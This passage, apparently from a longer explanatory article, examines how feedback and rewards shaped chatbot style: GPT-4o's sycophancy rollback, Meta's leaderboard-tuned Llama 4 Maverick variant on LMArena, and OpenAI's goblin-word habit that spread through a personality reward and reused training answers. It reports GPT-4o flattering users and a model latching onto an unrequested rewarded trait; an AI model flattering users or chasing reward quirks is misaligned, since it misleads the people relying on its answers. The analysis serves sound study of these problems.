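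OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem more simply to too much attention to short-term feedback. The rollback doesn't show which change was responsible, because it removed all of them at once. A stronger test would be to train the same update without the thumbs reward and see whether the flattery disappeared, but neither post reports such a test. The evidence that the update made ChatGPT more sycophantic is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the thumbs ratings were responsible.

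### The Llama 4 model on Arena

Votes on a public site such as LMArena can also influence a chatbot, and a high rank there is good publicity. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In the launch announcement, which Willison quotes on his AI blog, Meta reported an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one it had released.

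The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that it fell to fifth with style control. After users noticed that Maverick behaved differently elsewhere, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons and added the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to Willison, it also announced that it would update its policies.

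The published comparisons allowed outsiders to measure how the two versions differed. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had the released model answer the same prompts, then asked a Gemini model which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. Their score, which they call strength, works out as

> strength = share of pairs in which the Arena version shows more of the trait − share in which it shows less

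The Arena version scored 0.97 for wordiness, so it was wordier in at least 97% of pairs. It scored almost as high for bold and italic text (0.96) and enthusiasm (0.95). It tended to use less formal language (−0.37) and was slightly less likely to follow requested output formats strictly (−0.14). These scores measure how consistently the versions differed, not by how much.

The ranks don't establish that style accounts for three of the 30 places between second and 32nd and better content for the rest. Ordinary style control adjusts for length and Markdown but not for enthusiasm, and the experimental version also lost rank when Chen and colleagues adjusted for tone as well. The scores of neighbouring models were often very close, so a small change in score could move a model many places. The two versions may also have differed in the quality of their content, which Findeis and colleagues didn't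 set out to measure.

Meta may have benefited from voters' taste without training on their votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release. The site let some companies test variants privately and publish only the best result. If 27 equally good variants each receive a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the variants also differ in style, choosing the highest scorer favours the style voters like most, much as in best-of-N sampling.

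Training on votes can also raise a model's scores. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts. The gain could come from familiarity with the kinds of questions as well as from style. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had entered its own models on Arena.

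None of this establishes whether the experimental version's long, enthusiastic answers came from a reward model, from example answers or from choosing among variants. The Decoder later reported an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His remarks concern how Meta presented its results and don't explain how it produced the experimental version.

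### The goblins

The best-documented case concerns ChatGPT's use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the chatbot's answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

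The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT offered several preset personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for enthusiasm about science and a "playful use of language". The passages that OpenAI quotes don't mention goblins. OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward meant to encourage this personality. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with these words higher. The developers wanted playfulness, but the reward also favored mentions of goblins, which nobody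 had asked for.

The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, not answers, and it doesn't measure the size of the advantage. The comparison is also weaker than one between matched pairs, because an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the word. The distinction matters little for the spread of the habit, though, because training strengthens whatever accompanies a high score.

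The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet the habit also appeared without them. OpenAI followed both kinds of answer during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. If mentions doubled in Nerdy answers, in other words, they roughly doubled in ordinary answers too, from a much lower starting point. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other, and describes a loop that could then keep it growing:

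1. Training rewards playful answers.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from the examples and becomes still more likely to use the word.

The fourth step can spread the habit well beyond the conditions in which it was originally rewarded, because the model learns to imitate everything in an example answer. If developers reuse the answer without the Nerdy instructions, nothing in the example links the goblin to that personality.

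The fifth step matters because a rare word becomes more common only slowly at first, so a developer who checked only after the first round of training might see nothing worth fixing. Suppose a word appears in one answer in 1,000, and each round gives it the same advantage that lists had in the earlier example (0.20, with β at 0.1). If each round starts from the previous model, the word appears in 0.7% of answers after one round, 5% after two and 29% after three.

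OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which supports the fourth step. It also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 fell. It then removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered the words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction for Codex to suppress them.

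This account establishes its cause better than the GPT-4o posts do, because it traces a particular word through the reward, the training run and the later data. The goblin mentions in GPT-5.5 are especially strong evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions. However, the account doesn't include a second training run without the Nerdy reward. The fall in mentions after March is no substitute for that comparison, because removing a personality that produced two-thirds of the mentions would have reduced them whatever had caused the habit.

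The case also adds to the evidence on why models overuse certain words. Juzek and Ward could not establish that annotators' taste explains the overuse of words such as "nuanced". In this case, a reward for something else created the preference, and reusing the model's own answers in training helped to pass it on. A developer trying to find out why a model overuses a word should therefore check the rewards and the reused answers as well as the human comparisons.

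### Style as a user setting

In its first post about GPT-4o, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all, and it promised users more control. It added Professional, Candid and Quirky styles in November 2025 and separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headings and lists on 19 December. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) reports that users can choose more, less or the default for each setting.

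ChatGPT still had all four settings in September 2026, and OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes how they should affect its replies. With the emoji setting turned down, ChatGPT should use emojis sparingly in chatty replies and leave them out of informational ones. With the formatting setting turned up, it should add headings, lists and tables "when it helps", so the model still has to judge when a list is useful.

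The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports OpenAI's assurance that the settings affect only tone and style, not the chatbot's capabilities. But in the help page's example answers to a request for tips on preparing for a job interview, the content changes with the tone. The less warm version recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics in advance, while the warmer one omits both and adds some encouragement. The page requires less warm answers to stay as long and complete as before, but sets no such condition for warmer ones.

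These are short illustrations, and real answers may be more complete. Still, Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing models to be warm tended to increase their errors, so ChatGPT's accuracy at each setting is worth measuring. The help page gives no accuracy figures. It explains that the settings work alongside the chosen personality, custom instructions and saved memories, but not which of these takes priority when they conflict.

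Users who never open the menu get the default, which OpenAI continues to change. On 3 March 2026 it released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says the update improves tone and conversational flow, reduces unnecessary caveats and responds to user feedback. It adds that benchmarks don't always detect such problems. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI admitted the previous model could sound "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions.

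The phrase "user feedback" doesn't identify the training signal, because it could mean ratings, complaints or survey responses. The promise of fewer caveats also needs checking, because necessary ones may have been removed too.

### An independent comparison

A 2026 revision of the paper by Findeis and colleagues offers a partial check. They gave 500 prompts from Arena to models from three companies and compared each answer with one from GPT-4o. One of the models was GPT-5.3-Chat. This appears to be GPT-5.3 Instant, which developers can use under the name gpt-5.3-chat-latest, according to Ticong, in *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives*. A positive score means that the model showed the trait more often than GPT-4o did:

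| Trait | GPT-5-Chat | GPT-5.1-Chat | GPT-5.3-Chat | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordier | 0.23 | −0.85 | −0.58 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| More structured formatting | 0.42 | −0.63 | −0.47 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| More bold and italics | 0.69 | −0.50 | −0.43 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Friendlier | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| More casual | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

When both models were compared with GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Chat scored as friendlier and more casual than GPT-5.1-Chat, which fits OpenAI's emphasis on conversation. Their scores for acknowledging limitations or uncertainty were almost the same (0.02 for GPT-5.3-Chat and −0.02 for GPT-5.1-Chat), so there is no sign that the newer model hedged less on these prompts. The comparison doesn't include GPT-5.2, so it can't test what OpenAI says about the change from that model.

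ChatGPT's default style also changed more than its rivals' did. For each of 40 traits, Findeis and colleagues took the largest difference between any two models in a family. The average was 0.26 for the three newer ChatGPT models and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini, although the ChatGPT models were released closer together. A Gemini model judged the traits and could have favoured its own family. When they had a Claude model judge the Gemini answers as well, the two judges found significant differences in opposite directions in only 2.5% of cases.

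The companies' defaults have not moved in the same direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used bold and italics less than GPT-4o (−0.42), while the later Claude Opus 4.7 used them more. Gemini formatted its answers heavily throughout, but it almost stopped complimenting the user's question, with the score falling from 0.55 in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.03 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. ChatGPT became much plainer between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Arena voters' preference for structured answers can't explain that change, so something else in OpenAI's training or instructions must have outweighed it. We can't tell from comparing the finished models what that other influence was, or whether OpenAI intended the result.
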